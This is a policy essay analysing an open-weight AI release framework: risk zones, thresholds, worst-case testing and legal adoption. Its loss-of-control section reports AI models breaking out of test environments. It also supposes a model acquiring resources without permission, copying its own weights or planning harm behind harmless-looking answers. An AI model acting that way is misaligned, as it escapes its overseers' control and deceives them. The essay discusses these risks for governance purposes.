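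The framework adapts Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026 for advanced models of all kinds. Many procedures in Framework 2.0 assume that a developer can vet users, monitor them or withdraw a model. Tse and colleagues looked for the procedures that fail once the weights are public and proposed replacements. They limited the new framework to models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous fields, to avoid burdening others who publish open models.

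Both frameworks use red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning that the developer needs stronger precautions. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already described yellow lines and proposed requiring only basic testing below them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggested that developers could set separate red lines for deciding whether to open-source a model. Tse and colleagues keep the lines from Framework 2.0 but argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing them sooner.

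### Four things to assess

The framework has developers consider four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment is where people run the model and who supervises them. With open weights, this could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer, under any country's laws.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards, including what a well-resourced attacker could train it to do.
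- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example through good cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Tse and colleagues divide threat sources into four kinds of user. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents with it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computers comparable to the model developer's. A professional team can also strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users, so a model's developer can't dismiss a danger just because only experts could make the necessary changes.

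The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year, after software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Open weights can speed up these fixes by giving defenders a model to run on their own computers. Tse and colleagues say this benefit depends on whether defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers get hold of those models.

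Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI doubts that defenders can keep up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. Resilience also differs between countries, but weights published in one country are available everywhere. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society" without explaining which society a developer should consider. Very few capable models would pass if developers had to consider the least prepared society, but if they considered only their own, other countries would bear a risk that nobody had assessed for them.

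### Why open weights get a lower limit

The framework's most important claim is that an open-weight model becomes too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A closed model's provider can block some attempts at misuse, but anyone with an open model's weights can keep trying without supervision.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use a model to break into hospital networks, and officials will accept at most one success a year. The highest success rate they can accept for each person who gets past the safeguards is:

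*acceptable success rate = 1 / (1,000 × share who get past the safeguards)*

| Model | Share who get past the safeguards | Acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with strong safeguards | 5% | 2% |
| Closed, with weak safeguards | 50% | 0.2% |
| Open-weight | 100% | 0.1% |

The limit for the open-weight model is one-twentieth of the limit for the well-protected closed model, but half of the limit for the badly protected one. The argument therefore depends on closed models' safeguards working. Tse and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models.

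Expensive hardware can also reduce risk by limiting how many people can run a model. If only 200 of the 1,000 people could run the open-weight model, officials could accept a success rate of 0.5 per cent, which is higher than the rate they could accept for the badly protected closed model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of running the largest models concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But this advantage disappears if one of the 200 offers the other 800 access to a copy without safeguards.

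The framework also calls for worst-case tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and developers who use them could easily count the same danger twice. Suppose a closed model counts as dangerous if it scores 60 points on a hazard test, and an open-weight model scores 50 as released and 62 after an attacker trains it further. The worst-case score already puts the open-weight model over the limit. If its developer also lowered the limit because attackers can retrain the model, it would be counting the retraining risk twice. A developer using worst-case scores should lower the limit only to allow for the missing monitoring and account checks.

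### Green, yellow and red

After weighing the four dimensions, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Release options | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harm | Full release of the weights | Follow basic safety practices, document the model and collect reports of its effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, access for specific uses, or an API while the developer evaluates releasing the weights | Reduce the risk throughout development, with hosting platforms also taking measures |
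| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line | No release for now | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't reverse the release. Platforms, companies using the model and public authorities then have to limit the damage.

The approaches for open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed provider can manage yellow-zone risks with filters and identity checks for as long as it offers the model, but these measures stop working once the developer releases the weights. By that reasoning, a yellow model should become green before anyone can download it freely, though Tse and colleagues never state such a rule. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not assign it to a zone.

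The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested existing models against the zones in July 2025. Its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas of risk and found no model in the red zone. In cyber offence, no model had crossed even the yellow line. Such results go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported in a headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

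Tse and colleagues also match the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model well below this frontier needs only simplified evaluation, with the community and industry governing themselves. A model at the frontier needs standardized tests and shared safety guidance, and a model ahead of it needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring.

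This saves small projects a lot of work, but it has two weaknesses. First, open models usually trail closed ones by several months, so hardly any would be far enough ahead to need the outside audit. Second, once the best closed models can do serious damage, a model well below them may be dangerous too, and a simplified evaluation could miss this. The developer should therefore check a model's actual abilities before deciding that it needs only light testing.

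### Two models in the framework

One hypothetical model has 8 billion parameters, answers customers' questions and performs like the open models of two years earlier. Another has 600 billion parameters and matches the best closed models at finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Dimension | Small model, far behind | Large model, level with the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Laptops anywhere, with no central monitoring | Company or rented servers, with no central monitoring |
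| Threat source | Anyone | Mainly professional teams, but also anyone they give access to |
| Enabling capability | Fails basic hazard tests even after the developer removes its refusals | Completes 15 of 100 test attacks after further training |
| Societal resilience | Defenders already deal with better tools | Software companies need about three months to fix the flaws it finds |
| Likely zone | Green | Yellow or red |

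The small model has the less controlled environment and the larger group of potential attackers, but it can't help them much. Its developer would write a model card, publish the weights at once and provide a way to report problems. If the developer later trained the model to find software flaws, this result would no longer count, because the framework calls for new tests after any material change to a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release. A small model can be near the frontier in one narrow field even if it is poor at everything else.

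The developer of the large model would first have to decide whether 15 successful attacks in 100 crosses a red line. If not, it could give vetted software companies access while holding back the weights. Suppose that after three months these companies have fixed most of the flaws the model found, and the model now completes only six of 100 attacks on the updated software. The fall is good evidence that the delay helped, but the framework gives no threshold for deciding whether six is low enough.

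A cautious developer might wait because many hospitals haven't installed the updates. Another might publish because a competitor is about to release a similar model, so waiting wouldn't protect anyone for long. Both could defend their decisions under the framework, which calls for "a holistic judgment" rather than a separate test for each dimension. Tse and colleagues accept that developers with different tolerances for risk may reach different conclusions about the same model.

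The order of releases also affects the result, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether accumulated risk has changed the appropriate limit, but they don't explain how one developer should respond to risk that others created.

### Earlier proposals for gradual release

Before the framework was published, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had already proposed alternatives to full release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They suggested staged release, with hosted access for researchers and auditors. They argued that some future models would be too dangerous to open-source "at least initially" but might become safe as society grew more resilient. They also wanted risk assessments to cover what fine-tuning could add to a model. Tse and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure, but Seger and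 colleagues went further on enforcement. They expected that some developers would not adopt safety standards voluntarily, so governments would have to use liability, licences or fines.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, made a similar proposal in *Beyond the Binary*, which it wrote in July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. Models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value would go only to researchers with checked credentials. This arrangement is based on the UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to health data under security rules. Other users could experiment with a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without getting the weights.

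Verified downloads depend on every recipient keeping the file secure, and the LLaMA leak showed how quickly that can fail. A sandbox is safer because the weights stay with the host, but it may not suit researchers who need to examine a model's internals. Both arrangements cost money to run, and Özcan and colleagues think developers committed to openness should be ready to pay for them.

The two proposals differ most in who must be convinced that a model is safe enough to release. Tse and colleagues let the developer judge whether the risk is tolerable. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They also accept that some models may never be safe to publish, and say a developer "must not" release them. The red zone is similar but only suspends the release until the developer reassesses the model.

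Letting public institutes set the thresholds would not remove the disagreement. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse, by the US National Academies and the research organization RAND. Both found that current AI could not create a biological threat without human expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialized design tools, while RAND studied general language models and considered the danger much more urgent. An institute would still have to choose between such assessments, though it would have less commercial interest in the choice than a developer would.

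### No numbers and no enforcement

Tse and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and refer readers to Framework 2.0 for the red lines. They point out that nobody has yet set thresholds specific to open weights, and a single number would fit badly with their view that the acceptable level depends on society's defences. These are good reasons not to invent a precise figure, but without one a developer can decide to publish a model first and justify its green rating afterwards.

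The EU's Code of Practice requires more of its signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarizes one of the Code's measures as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and to explain how those thresholds guide decisions. Companies still choose the thresholds, but the AI Office can compare a model's results with a limit the company set beforehand.

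The framework is also voluntary, and Tse and colleagues have no power to impose it. They offer it as a starting point for the field and invite others to improve it, which makes sense while experts disagree about the right methods. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, so Chinese developers may not face binding rules soon.

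Özcan and colleagues show what can go wrong when each company decides for itself what to release. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on a general index of capabilities. The comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because the index didn't measure help with weapons, but it does show that a cautious company can't protect the public if a competitor publishes a similar model.

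Z.AI has an obvious interest in the subject. Three of the framework's eight contributors work there, and the framework presents the company's own release as an example to follow. Some of the framework goes against that interest, particularly the lower limits for open weights and the call for worst-case tests. But it gives no numbers, which favours Z.AI because the company can accept the principles without committing to withhold any particular model. Z.AI would show more commitment if it published the zone, test results and reasons for its next release than it does with the framework alone.

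### Leaving out loss of control

The framework covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can't stop it from acting against their wishes. Tse and colleagues say they left it out because there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

The events of 2026 give them some support. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments while running on systems the companies controlled, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the breakouts.

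Concordia AI nevertheless takes the danger seriously elsewhere. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes its monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 developers and treats loss of control as one of four main risks. In May 2026, a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In the framework, Concordia AI and Z.AI also ask developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, because a model could plan something harmful while its answers look harmless.

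Openness could also plausibly make matters worse. Seger and colleagues listed the possibility that a model might obtain money and computers without permission or copy its own weights, though they called this more speculative than other risks. An open model could copy itself by downloading its weights, which a closed model would have to steal. If a copy then caused trouble, the original developer couldn't shut it down.

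None of this is evidence of actual harm, so the framework's factual claim may well be right. But Tse and colleagues lower the limit for misuse without waiting for proof of harm, because developers can't recall released weights. The same reasoning supports at least testing for loss of control before release, even if it doesn't justify a stricter limit yet.

### What a law could adopt

Worst-case testing is the easiest part of the framework to turn into law, because officials can check whether a developer did it. Not every developer would have to pay for the full procedure. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with cheap methods such as multiple-choice tests, because a low enough score may rule out elevated risk. A law could allow this, provided the developer removes the model's refusals before testing.

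A law could also adopt the rule about testing again after a material change. A test of the older model would miss changes from further training like GLM-5.3's. Before publishing the new weights, the developer would have to report what it changed and which tests it repeated.

The EU could reflect the argument for lower limits in the AI Act by adding two criteria to Annex XIII, which guides the Commission's decisions on systemic risk. The criteria would be how the developer plans to release the model and how easily users could remove its safeguards, both of which Recital 110 already mentions. The Commission could then more easily justify designating an open-weight model that falls below the compute threshold, provided it knew of the model before release.

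Hosting platforms could have duties too. Tse and colleagues see them as the natural place for identity checks once the developer no longer controls access. They cite research showing that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A law could require large platforms to check who downloads models under restricted access and to keep the original terms attached to modified copies. This would make dangerous versions harder to find, although people could still share files elsewhere.

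The overall judgement is much less suitable for a law. A regulator can't easily fine a company for weighing four dimensions badly, and companies would not know in advance what they had to achieve. So a public body would have to set a measurable limit for each danger. It should also assess resilience, because a developer in another country can only guess at facts that a health ministry can find out, such as how long hospitals take to install updates.

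A law would also need to settle who is responsible for the harm when one person alters a published model and another misuses it, a question Tse and colleagues leave open. It could make the developer responsible for changes that its tests should have anticipated, such as the removal of refusals, and the modifier responsible for new dangerous abilities. If the modifier is anonymous, however, victims and regulators may be able to hold only the original developer responsible.
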